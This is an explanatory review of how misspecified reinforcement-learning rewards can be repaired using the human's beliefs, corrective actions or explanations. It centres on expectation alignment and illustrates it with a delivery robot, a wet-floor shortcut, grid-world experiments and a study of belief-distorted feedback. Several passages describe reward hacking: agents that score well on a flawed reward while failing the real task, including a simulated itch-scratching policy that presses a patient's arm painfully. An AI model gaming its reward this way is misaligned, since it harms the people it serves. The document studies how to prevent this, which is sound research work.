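# Correcting a misspecified reward with knowledge of the human's decision problem, corrective actions or explanations

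## What a misspecified reward is and what else a human can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from a numerical score called a reward. Usually a person writes the reward function, the rule that assigns the score, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. People often write a rule that differs from what they meant, which researchers call a misspecified reward. The algorithm still optimises that rule, and the resulting behaviour may be useless or dangerous. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on a misspecified reward but does badly at the real task.

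Experts make this mistake even on easy tasks. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 practitioners to train the best agent they could in a small grid world. The agent had to keep its hunger sated for as many steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. More than half of the practitioners (53%) wrote a reward whose optimal behaviour departed significantly from what they wanted. They tended to score each situation and action by how good it looked on its own, but a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. A small bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly may therefore outweigh the goal.

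So asking the same people to try harder does not seem to be enough. Several research groups have instead looked for information besides the reward: what the designer believed about the task, which of the agent's actions the designer would change, or whether the designer agrees with an explanation of the reward.

### The task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step that has passed, and J_r(π) is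 the expected, or average, return of policy π under reward r. An optimal policy maximizes this expected return. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value follows an optimal policy.

For example, a robot has to carry a parcel from a dock to a shelf. The designer's written reward gives +10 for delivery and −1 for every step, with no discounting. The robot can reach the shelf in four steps along a corridor or in two steps by a shortcut across a wet floor.

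| Route | Steps | Return under the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Shortcut over the wet floor | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

At the dock, setting off down the corridor has a Q-value of 6 and entering the shortcut has a Q-value of 8, so the robot takes the shortcut and crosses the wet floor. The designer would not want that, but left the wet floor out of the reward because they believe the shortcut is locked.

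### Two definitions of misspecification

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define misspecification by lost return. They suppose that the human has an intended reward r, which nobody can observe directly, and they call a written reward r̂ misspecified in an environment when

J_r(optimal policy for r̂) < J_r(optimal policy for r).

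A written reward is misspecified when the policy that is best by that reward earns less intended reward than the best policy could. Suppose the intended reward equals the written one minus a penalty p for crossing the wet floor. The corridor is still worth 6, but the shortcut is worth 8 − p, so the written reward is misspecified exactly when p is greater than 2. With p = 10, the robot still chooses the shortcut, which earns an intended reward of −2, 8 less than the corridor.

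Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, represent what the human expects to see as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as zero for the wet floor and above zero for the shelf. They call a reward misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent's real environment breaks at least one expectation. They apply this definition only to rewards that look adequate to the person who wrote them, meaning that every policy the person thinks the agent might choose would meet the expectations in the person's own model of the task. The delivery reward looks adequate in this sense because, in the designer's model, the shortcut is locked and the corridor is the only way to the shelf. The designer therefore could not find the fault by checking the reward against that model.

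The delivery reward is misspecified under both definitions when p is above 2, but the definitions can give different results when policies tie. If the designer had written a wet-floor penalty of exactly 2, both routes would have a written return of 6. The reward would be misspecified by broken expectations because one optimal policy crosses the wet floor. Whether it would be misspecified by lost return depends on which of the two optimal policies the agent settles on.

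A more important difference is that an expectation is a fixed limit, while a reward allows trade-offs. If a designer minds the wet floor only a little, with p = 1, the shortcut is worth 7 by the intended reward, and the robot should cross. But the same designer, thinking the shortcut was locked, may well have expected the robot never to be there, and crossing would violate that expectation. People form expectations inside their own model of the task, where meeting them may not reduce the reward, and they might drop some of them on learning the truth. In the running example, the designer would keep this expectation.

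The definitions also differ on whether an intended reward must exist. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward can both look right to the human and produce the expected behaviour in the real environment. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human has confused the two. Reward depends only on the current state and action, and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the human can only reward pressing one switch or the other. Any such reward that sends the agent to the safe state in the human's model sends it to the unsafe one in reality. The example depends on this restriction, because a reward for *arriving* in the safe state, which the MDP of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allows, would work in both models. A single reward also works for the delivery robot, since adding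 a wet-floor penalty above 2 makes it take the corridor whether or not the shortcut is locked.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. That seems too strict for the purpose of repair, because a reward may misrank two bad behaviours that no good policy would produce. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified learning setting, that some errors in a reward barely affect what an agent learns, and that others help by steering the agent away from mediocre behaviour on which it would otherwise get stuck. A reward can therefore be inaccurate without being misspecified.

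### Where the error comes from

The simplest way to misspecify a reward is to leave out something that matters. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, with a reward that covered health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger agents imposed restrictions early, when there were few visible signs of infection. This scored well on the written reward but might have provoked unrest in a real city.

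Misspecification remains a problem when a language model writes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write reward code and revise it based on the results. One of the resulting policies, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward either left out force or gave it too little weight, so a policy could score well while hurting the patient.

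Counting something too lightly is an error of weights. If the delivery designer had remembered the wet floor but set the penalty at only 1, the robot would still have crossed it, because crossing would return 7 and avoiding it 6. Even a small reward can lead to very bad behaviour when the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with a final goal and an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards it. If the written reward gives even a little for the intermediate goal, the best policy may be to stay there forever, because going on to the final goal means a long stretch without that reward.

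False beliefs about the environment are a third source, and the hardest for the designer to notice. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, point out that people leave unsaid what they think will happen anyway. They imagine a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and expects to walk past certain landmarks. The tourist has never heard of the metro, so does not think to say "above ground", and the agent may plan a metro trip that passes none of the landmarks. The delivery designer likewise said nothing about the wet floor because of a false belief. Someone repairing the reward could guess such an omission if they knew about the belief behind it.

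Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments and counted five that led to poor performance on the true reward. Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights did so. The count slightly understates the harm, because longer training on one of the rewards counted as harmless, in an Atari game, eventually lowered the true reward too. Harm also depends on how capable the agent is. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones held the cars on the ramp so that they would not slow the traffic already there. Both definitions of misspecification concern optimal policies, and a weak agent may never find the policy that reveals the fault.

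### How a human judgement becomes evidence

To use anything a person says or does as evidence about the intended reward, a method needs some account of how people choose. Most use noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). For a choice between two courses of behaviour, A and B, this gives the logistic formula

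P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) is the return of A. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person almost always picks the better option.

Suppose the designer learns that the shortcut is open, compares the two routes and picks the corridor. Take β = 1 and two candidate rewards that are equally likely beforehand, one with no wet-floor penalty and one with a penalty of 10. With no penalty, the corridor is worse by 2, and the formula gives a 12% chance that the designer would pick it. With the penalty, the corridor is better by 8, and the chance is over 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, the designer's choice raises the probability of the penalised reward from 50% to about 89%. The updated probabilities of the candidate rewards form a posterior over rewards. Jeon and colleagues show that the same method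 covers comparisons, physical corrections, switching a robot off, and even the written reward itself, which they treat as a choice among the rewards a designer could have written.

The formula treats human error as random noise around the right answer, but real errors are often not random. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that cognitive biases push judgements in consistent directions, and they propose a lower β for judgements that look biased. False beliefs cause a similar problem. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a case in which a person's choices rest on a wrong idea of where actions lead, while the agent interprets those choices using the true transitions. The agent then learns a reward that mixes what the person wants with what they believe. In one grid world, it learns a high reward for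 moving left from the leftmost cell, although the move goes nowhere and is penalised. More data of this kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong reward.

### What else a human can supply

One kind of extra information is the human's decision problem, or human's model, which consists of the actions the designer thinks the agent has and what the designer thinks they lead to. It is in effect an MDP without its reward. If the robot knew that the designer believed the shortcut was locked, it could infer that the designer expected it to take the corridor, and it could ask before entering the wet area. Expectation alignment, the approach of Mechergui and Sreedharan, aims to recover expectations from known beliefs in this way.

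A human can also supply corrective actions. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up in which a person looks at a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, picks a state and names an action that seems better than the one the agent took. If nothing needs changing, the person can leave the stretch alone. For the delivery robot, a single correction at the dock, telling it to take the corridor, would be enough. The person doesn't need to know why the robot went wrong, but does have to see it go wrong or start to.

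The remaining kind is a judgement about feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature of a state contributed to that state's reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to check and improve a reward that an agent has learned. On the wet floor, an attribution for the delivery reward would give wetness a score of zero, and a designer could object to that score without watching the robot cross.

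Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that earlier methods of this kind rest on "more restrictive assumptions" than their own, and they include methods that must start from a nearly optimal written reward. Their alternative, preference-based reward repair, learns a correction to the written reward from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. They add that their test environments meet none of the other methods' assumptions. Their criticism is plausible, since few designers could write down their beliefs as an MDP. But they are proponents of a rival method, they make the criticism in a short review of related work, and they did not measure how hard any of this information is to get. The three kinds of information also require very different things of a person, and something that is impractical to supply for an epidemic simulator with hundreds of state variables may be easy to supply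 for a robot with two routes to a shelf.

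## Using the human's known beliefs to recover what they expected

If a robot knows that the delivery designer believes the shortcut is locked, it can reason backwards from the written reward to what the designer expected. The designer accepted the reward, so the behavior it leads to in the building they imagined must have been acceptable. Mechergui and Sreedharan turned this reasoning into an algorithm, expectation alignment, which takes the written reward, the human's model and an accurate model of the real environment. It either returns a policy that meets the human's expectations or determines that none exists, and the robot may question the human along the way. Someone has to supply the human's model, because the algorithm does not learn it.

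The idea grew out of a simpler problem, in which the user states a goal instead of a reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, proposed a way to recover a user's true goal from information the user gave while holding wrong beliefs about the agent. Mechergui's master's thesis on the same work, also titled *Goal Alignment* (2024), illustrates the method with a household robot that has to make tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the user forgot to ask for good ones. The user does suggest a plan, which is to fetch the ladder, climb it and take the leaves from there. The robot cannot follow this plan because it cannot climb ladders, but it can simulate the plan in the user's model. It finds that the plan would end with good tea in the cup and a ladder beside the cupboard, and it can then ask which of these the user cares about. Expectation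 alignment applies the same reasoning when the user has supplied only a reward.

### Expectations as limits on visits

The algorithm describes behaviour by how often the agent is in each state. The occupancy frequency x(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with each occurrence after t steps weighted by γᵗ. Summing x(s, a) over all actions gives x(s), the frequency of the state. With γ = 0.99, a cell that the robot is certain to pass through once, after three steps, has a frequency of 0.99³, or about 0.97. A state the policy never reaches has a frequency of 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe frequencies as lying between 0 and 1, which strictly requires multiplying them all by 1 − γ. This scaling doesn't affect their algorithm, which only distinguishes zero from more than zero.

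The frequencies of a real policy have to balance. For every state s,

Σ_a x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ × Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) × T(s′, a′, s).

The left side is how often the agent is in s. The right side counts the arrivals in s, where δ(s, s₀) is 1 if s is the start state and 0 otherwise, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations describe a policy, and its expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a). Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. This is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

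In this notation, the delivery designer's expectation set is x(wet floor) = 0 and x(shelf) > 0. An expectation may also cover several states together or set a limit other than zero. It can even concern order, such as visiting a charging station before the shelf, if the state records whether the robot has been to the station. Mechergui and Sreedharan suppose only that such constraints can represent what people expect, not that people think in these terms.

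Asking the designer for the list instead of the reward may not be easier, because the list could be much longer. The designer would also probably leave the wet floor off the list for the same reason they left it out of the reward.

The human's planning function takes a model and a reward and returns the set of policies that the human thinks the agent might choose. A reward is human-sufficient if all these policies meet the expectations in the human's model, as they do for the delivery reward. In the basic algorithm, the planning function returns every policy that is optimal in the human's model. This assumes that the designer can work out optimal behaviour in the building they imagine.

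### From the reward back to the expectations

The algorithm handles two kinds of expectation about the states a policy visits. Forbidden states must have a visit frequency of zero, and goal states must have one above zero. If the wet floor were forbidden and some optimal policy in the designer's model crossed it, the designer would reject the reward because the robot might choose that policy. Since the designer accepted the reward, no optimal policy in that model can visit a forbidden state. Every optimal policy in the model must also visit every goal state, because the designer would have had reason to reject the reward if even one skipped a goal state such as the shelf.

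A state that no optimal policy visits may be forbidden, or it may just be out of the way. The algorithm can therefore find only candidates for the forbidden and goal states, but if the assumptions hold, the candidates include all the true ones.

To find them, the algorithm first computes V*, the highest return achievable in the human's model under the written reward. It then runs two linear programs for each state sᵢ. Both use the human's transition probabilities, and the constraint Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a) = V* restricts them to optimal policies.

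- **Forbidden test.** Maximise Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a) + α × x(sᵢ), where α is a positive number. The first term is stuck at V*, so the program looks for the optimal policy that visits sᵢ most. If x(sᵢ) is still zero at the maximum, no optimal policy goes there, and sᵢ is a candidate forbidden state.
- **Goal test.** Add the constraint x(sᵢ) = 0. If the program then has no solution, no optimal policy can avoid sᵢ, and sᵢ is a candidate goal state.

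A cruder method would treat high-reward states as goals and low-reward states as forbidden. It would mistake an intermediate step for a goal whenever a designer rewards that step to encourage the agent, and it would miss the wet floor because the delivery reward does not account for it.

In the delivery task, both routes run from the dock to the shelf. The corridor route passes through three corridor cells, and the shortcut crosses the wet floor. Expectation alignment needs a discount factor below 1, so this example uses γ = 0.99, which lowers the corridor's return from 6 to 5.76 and the shortcut's from 8 to 7.91. In the designer's model the shortcut is locked, and the only optimal policy takes the corridor, so the wet floor is the only candidate forbidden state. The candidate goals are the dock, the shelf and all three corridor cells, although the designer cares only about the shelf.

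### Choosing the questions

The robot now turns to the real environment and looks for a policy that avoids every candidate forbidden state and visits every candidate goal. There may be none, so the next program lets the robot break these requirements at a cost. It gives each candidate a slack variable d(s), a number that is zero when the policy meets the requirement for that state and positive when it does not:

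- minimise the sum of all d(s), with every d(s) ≥ 0;
- balance the frequencies using the real transition probabilities;
- for each candidate forbidden state, x(s) − d(s) = 0;
- for each candidate goal state, x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number.

If all the slack variables are zero, the robot has a policy that meets every requirement and has nothing to ask. Otherwise, it asks about each state with positive slack, "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" If the human says yes, the requirement becomes a hard constraint, and if the human says no, it is removed. The robot then solves the program again. It stops when it finds a policy with no slack or when the hard constraints contradict each other. It must stop eventually because it asks about each state a limited number of times.

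The ε corrects the program as Mechergui and Sreedharan print it, where the goal constraint is x(s) + d(s) ≥ 0 and the hard constraint for confirmed goals is x(s) ≥ 0. Frequencies are never negative, so every policy satisfies both, including one that never leaves the dock. In their proof, the slack is positive when a goal is out of reach, so they meant a frequency above zero. A linear program can't require a frequency strictly above zero, but it can require at least ε. Under the printed constraint, an agent in a grid world could nearly always shuttle between two harmless cells and ask nothing. Their experiments did produce questions, so the code presumably enforces a stronger constraint.

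The value of ε must be smaller than the frequency of any genuine visit. With γ = 0.9, a cell 100 steps away has a frequency of about 0.00003. A small ε also permits a policy that wanders and delivers the parcel one time in a hundred, because the program doesn't reward speed. The natural remedy, which the delivery example below assumes, is a second program that keeps the slack at zero and maximises the written reward.

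### The delivery robot under expectation alignment

With the corridor open, the corridor policy visits all the candidate goals and avoids the wet floor. Every slack variable is zero, and the robot takes the corridor without asking anything. This is what the designer wanted, even though the reward doesn't account for the floor.

If something blocks the corridor at its entrance, the robot can reach the shelf only by the shortcut. With ε = 0.01, a robot that always uses the shortcut has a slack of 0.99 for the wet floor and 0.01 for each of the three corridor cells it misses, for a total of 1.02. A robot that stays at the dock misses the corridor cells and the shelf, for a total of 0.04. Staying at the dock has the lowest total slack, so the robot asks which of the corridor cells and the shelf it needs to visit. The designer answers that it needs to visit only the shelf. In the second round,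 the robot must reach the shelf, which requires crossing the wet floor, so it asks whether it needs to avoid the floor. If it does, the constraints contradict each other and the robot reports that no policy satisfies them.

| Corridor | Wet floor | Questions | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unwanted | 0 | Takes the corridor |
| Open | Harmless | 0 | Takes the corridor and gives up a return of about 2 |
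| Blocked | Unwanted | 5 | Reports that no policy meets the expectations |
| Blocked | Harmless | 5 | Crosses the wet floor |

When the corridor is open and the floor is harmless, caution keeps the robot off a better route. The designer would be glad for it to take the shortcut, but the robot never finds this out because it asks only when it is stuck. It also avoids useful options that the designer did not know it had, as long as the designer's own route is open. For example, a moving walkway that the designer has never heard of is a candidate forbidden state, so the robot stays off it.

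The five questions in the blocked case are also more than the problem needs, since only the shelf and the floor matter. Some questions were about the corridor cells because the robot cannot distinguish places the designer wanted it to visit from places that just happened to be on the only route.

### What the experiments measured

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five grid-world domains. In one, the robot could use a moving walkway that the human didn't know about. In the other four, the human was wrong about obstacles, about which doors between four rooms the robot could use, about where puddles and other terrain were, or about the paths through a maze. They made each human model by slightly altering the real task. The expectation set always consisted of reaching the goal and avoiding some randomly chosen cells. A computer with access to the true expectations answered the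 questions.

| Domain | Grid | Questions (mean) | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the reward-based baseline (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4×4 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Walkway | 11×11 | 14.25 | 138.6 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4×4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Obstacles | 11×11 | 11.75 | 134.5 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 5×5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.42 |
| Four rooms | 12×12 | 4.44 | 225.0 | 1 |
| Puddle | 5×5 | 3 | 13.2 | 1.13 |
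| Puddle | 11×11 | 2.44 | 132.5 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 3×3 | 1.66 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Maze | 9×9 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 1.42 |

Across all the grids, the robot's average number of questions was between 2% and 18% of the number of cells, far fewer than if it had asked about everything. These averages are rough. On the 9×9 walkway grid, the mean was 4.5 questions with a standard deviation of 4.8. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe five random instances of each grid size, but five whole numbers cannot average 14.25 or 1.66, two of the reported means, so some of the means must come from a different number of runs.

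The last column of the table covers a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The full method computes a posterior over rewards, a step Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped to save time. Instead, they gave the baseline their own candidate sets, with a high reward for each candidate goal and a negative reward for each candidate forbidden state, and it maximised the total. Unsurprisingly, the baseline broke at least one expectation in most cases, since it could ask no questions and a large enough sum of goal rewards could outweigh a penalty. The comparison supports using hard constraints and questions rather than a weighted sum of the same candidates, but it provides little evidence about full inverse reward design, which was not run.

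Mechergui and Sreedharan also compared their method with a query method from Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), which solved none of the problems within the limit of 30 minutes each. The query method starts from a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean, and assumes that the agent may not change a feature until the user has allowed it. It computes the dominating policies, which are the best policies for each possible combination of permitted and forbidden changes. It then picks the question, about at most k features, with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most return the agent could lose by asking that question instead of a better one.

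In the worst case, the number of dominating policies doubles with each relevant feature, and the method spent its time finding them. The comparison set k at 2 and treated all features as unknown. If it counted every cell of an 11×11 grid as a feature, it had 121 features. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues used 6×6 grids with ten carpets of uncertain status, which allow at most 1,024 combinations, and ensured that a safe path always existed. They also designed the method to use a single query to improve a policy that is already safe, whereas expectation alignment must first find an acceptable policy.

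In the delivery task, this difference in purpose helps the rival when the corridor is open. The rival would calculate that the shortcut is worth about 2 more than the corridor if the floor is harmless, and it would ask about the floor. Expectation alignment does not ask in this case, so it misses that gain. The rival also does not need the human's model, although it must know the goal and have the wet floor on its list of features.

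Mechergui and Sreedharan did not test against a fairer baseline that already existed. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked on a very similar problem. They aimed to ask about as few side effects as possible until the agent either finds a safe policy or proves that there is none. With the corridor blocked and the goal known, such a method would need only one question, about the floor.

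### When the guarantee holds

Mechergui and Sreedharan state that their method is guaranteed not to choose a policy that breaks an expectation. Their argument is sound within its assumptions, because the candidates include every true forbidden and goal state, the robot drops a candidate only when the human says it doesn't matter, and the final policy meets every remaining requirement. But the experiments could not have revealed a violation, because the robot had exact human models and received a correct answer to every question.

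A single wrong entry in the robot's copy of the designer's beliefs can defeat the guarantee. Suppose the copy has the shortcut open, although the designer thinks it is locked. In that copy the shortcut returns 7.91 and the corridor 5.76, so the only optimal policy crosses the wet floor. The wet floor therefore becomes a candidate goal instead of a candidate forbidden state, and the three corridor cells become candidate forbidden states. In the real building the robot can satisfy all of these requirements by crossing the wet floor, so it crosses without asking any questions, exactly as it would if it optimised the written reward.

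This is also the entry a careless engineer would get wrong. Someone who does not know what the designer believes might well fill in the true state of the building, and the algorithm would then lose the information that makes it work. A robot also can't avoid the problem by ignoring beliefs and learning from human feedback instead, because false beliefs distort feedback too. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) also found this distortion in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

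The guarantee also depends on designers accepting a reward only after correctly working out what it leads to. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the mistakes that Booth and colleagues saw practitioners make. Suppose the delivery designer adds a bonus of 3 for entering the first corridor cell, to encourage the robot to set off. A trip from the dock to that cell and back incurs a penalty of 2 and earns 3, so the optimal policy, even in the designer's own model, is to go back and forth forever. No optimal policy reaches the shelf, so the algorithm lists the shelf as a candidate *forbidden* state. Going back and forth meets every requirement on the list, so the robot never asks a question.

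Mechergui and Sreedharan extend the method to designers who plan imperfectly. They apply noisily rational choice to whole policies and consider every policy whose probability is above some cut-off. The designer may have had any of these policies in mind, so a state is a candidate forbidden state if at least one of them avoids it, and a candidate goal if at least one visits it. In the linear programs, the return now only has to exceed the value that corresponds to the cut-off, and the forbidden test checks whether some such policy has x(sᵢ) = 0. The printed goal test needs another small repair, because it accepts a state whenever the program has a solution, without requiring the policy to visit that state.

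This change can make the sets much larger. Suppose the designer's building also has a dry back passage with five cells, which takes six steps. Its return is about 3.66, compared with 5.76 for the corridor, so a perfectly rational designer would never expect the robot to use it. At β = 1, however, a noisily rational designer choosing between these two routes would pick the back passage about 11% of the time, and a cut-off of 5% would include it. The three corridor cells and the five back-passage cells then belong to both sets, because for each cell, one plausible policy visits it and another avoids it. The robot can't both visit and avoid a cell, so it has to ask at least eight questions even with the corridor open, whereas the basic version asks none. Mechergui and Sreedharan ran no experiment with the extension and give no rule for choosing the cut-off.

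The extension would not help the designer who added the bonus of 3, because the noisily rational formula allows only for random mistakes and the designer's was systematic. Going back and forth returns about 51 and delivering the parcel about 9, so at β = 1 the formula gives odds of more than a billion billion to one against the delivery policy.

The method also needs truthful answers, and a person may answer wrongly in good faith. A designer who believes the shortcut is locked might tell the robot not to bother avoiding the wet floor, since it can't get there anyway, and the robot would take this as permission. Or the question might alert the designer to the mistake. Nobody has tested which is more likely, because no person answered the questions in the experiments.

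The rule that a forbidden state must have a frequency of exactly zero can be impossible to satisfy when actions are unreliable. If the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of skidding from the corridor onto the wet floor, no route to the shelf satisfies the rule, and the robot has to ask the designer. The designer can then only forbid the floor completely or drop the requirement. Mechergui and Sreedharan's general definition allows a limit such as "at most 0.01", but their algorithm does not infer such limits.

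Finally, the state space has to be finite and fairly small. The algorithm solves two linear programs per state before querying the human, so a 12×12 grid needs 288 of them plus one for V*. On the walkway grids, the algorithm took 18 times as long when there were 7.6 times as many cells. A task described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states and would need two million programs, each with a million balance equations. Solving the human's model once can replace all the forbidden tests, because it gives the optimal actions in each state, and following those actions from the start finds every state that an optimal policy can visit. But the robot still has to solve both models exactly, and someone has to write down the human's model state by state.

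### Relaxing the need for one known model

The most direct follow-up drops the assumption that the robot knows exactly what the human believes. Tulli and colleagues give the robot a set of possible human models that includes the true one. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all these models and treats them as candidate subgoals. A bottleneck is a state that every path to the goal passes through, so a user may not mention it.

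To test for a bottleneck, the method puts a large penalty on the state and a small reward on the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, it can reach the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. Tulli and colleagues show that the test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so even an infinite set of human models reduces to a finite number of cases. The robot then works out which groups of subgoals it can achieve together and plans its questions as a separate MDP that heavily penalizes each question. It asks first about bottlenecks it cannot reach, since no plan can succeed until it knows whether those are subgoals. It stops once it can achieve everything that might still be a subgoal, or once it learns that it cannot achieve the confirmed subgoals.

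This makes the robot less vulnerable to the wrong entry described above. If it is unsure whether the designer thinks the shortcut is locked, it keeps both models. The corridor cells are bottlenecks in the model with the locked shortcut, so they stay on the list, and the robot takes the corridor. The method can handle only limited uncertainty, though. Tulli and colleagues remark that one could always include every possible transition function, but every state is a bottleneck under some transition function, so a robot that rules nothing out has to treat every state as a candidate.

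The method also covers only states the robot should visit and can't represent forbidden ones. With the corridor blocked, the delivery robot would therefore ask about the corridor cells, be told they don't matter, and cross the wet floor.

Tulli and colleagues compared their planned questions with asking about every bottleneck. On 4×4 grids, planning reduced the number of questions from between 3.7 and 4.8 to between 2.0 and 3.3. On 8×8 grids, it reduced the number from 11.6 to about 3.2 in three of the four environments, but did not reduce it in the fourth, which had four connected rooms. Each configuration had only three trials, and several of the differences on 6×6 grids were not statistically significant. The 8×8 grids took more than five minutes each. As in the earlier work, a program answered the questions, and they left user studies for later.

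Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, replaced the exact algorithm with language models. They took 500 problems from five standard planning domains, hid one to five of the human's goals from the robot, and added false facts to the human's beliefs about the starting situation. Each language model received the robot's model, the human's model and the human's plan, and had to name all the human's goals. None of the models asked a question unless prompted to. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, did best in a planetary rover domain, where it found 75% of the hidden goals and got the complete hidden set right in 56% of problems. In a satellite domain, it got the complete set right in only 15%. Models also named goals the human did not have. Mistral-Small-24B did this in 82% of its answers in a block-stacking domain.

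The models cannot avoid some of these errors without asking questions. The human's plan shows the final situation the human expected, but not always which facts in it were goals and which were by-products, as with the ladder beside the cupboard. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions before answering, performance improved greatly in some domains but not in all. They tested open-weight models of 24 to 70 billion parameters, which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what language models can now do. Another language model, with full knowledge of the goals, played the human because experiments with people would have been too expensive. The robot's side was still given the human's model instead of having to infer it.

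## Whether a human's beliefs about the environment can be learned

Expectation alignment starts from a copy of the human's model, and one wrong entry in the copy can send the delivery robot across the wet floor. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could learn the model first, and point to two methods that infer people's beliefs from what they do or approve of. Such methods can work only if false beliefs detectably affect behaviour. Researchers had mostly assumed this until Shaheen and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial.

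### A trial of beliefs and feedback

The 211 participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 cells with 12 to 25 holes. On firm ground, the best route runs right past the edges of the holes. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of sliding towards a hole from a cell next to it, so the best route stays farther away. The researchers computed both routes for every map and chose maps where the two routes differed widely.

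The researchers randomly assigned each participant to maps that showed either dry grass or ice. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, and drew their own route as a baseline. They then received one of two instructions, again at random, presented as "more information". The safe instruction described stable ground on which cliff edges are "completely safe", and the danger instruction described extremely slippery tiles that slope towards the cliffs. Neither recommended a route, because the researchers wanted to change participants' beliefs and not just get them to comply.

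After rating the risk again, participants played three games in random order, each with five scored maps and a different type of feedback. They gave preferences by choosing between two routes, corrections by dragging a planned route into a better shape, and off-switch interventions by placing obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan. The researchers scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground rather than firm ground, so a high score means cautious feedback.

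A mediation analysis then split the effect of the instructions on feedback into an indirect part, which passes through perceived risk, and a direct part, which does not. The indirect effect is a × b, where a is the effect of the instruction on perceived risk and b is the effect of perceived risk on feedback among people given the same instruction. The table gives the effects of the safe instruction compared with the danger instruction, in standard deviations.

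| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction → perceived risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived risk → cautious feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero, so people who thought the ground was safer gave less cautious feedback, although Elfie's goal had not changed. The indirect effect did not differ significantly between grass and ice. There was also no significant difference between preferences, corrections and off-switch interventions. This gives no reason to hope that changing the type of feedback would solve the problem, though it doesn't prove that the three types are equally vulnerable.

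Perceived risk accounts for about 56% of the instruction's total effect on grass and only about 33% on ice. The rest is a direct effect, possibly because some participants did what they thought the researchers wanted or because a single five-point question measured their beliefs poorly. The researchers also randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the link from belief to feedback depends on statistical controls.

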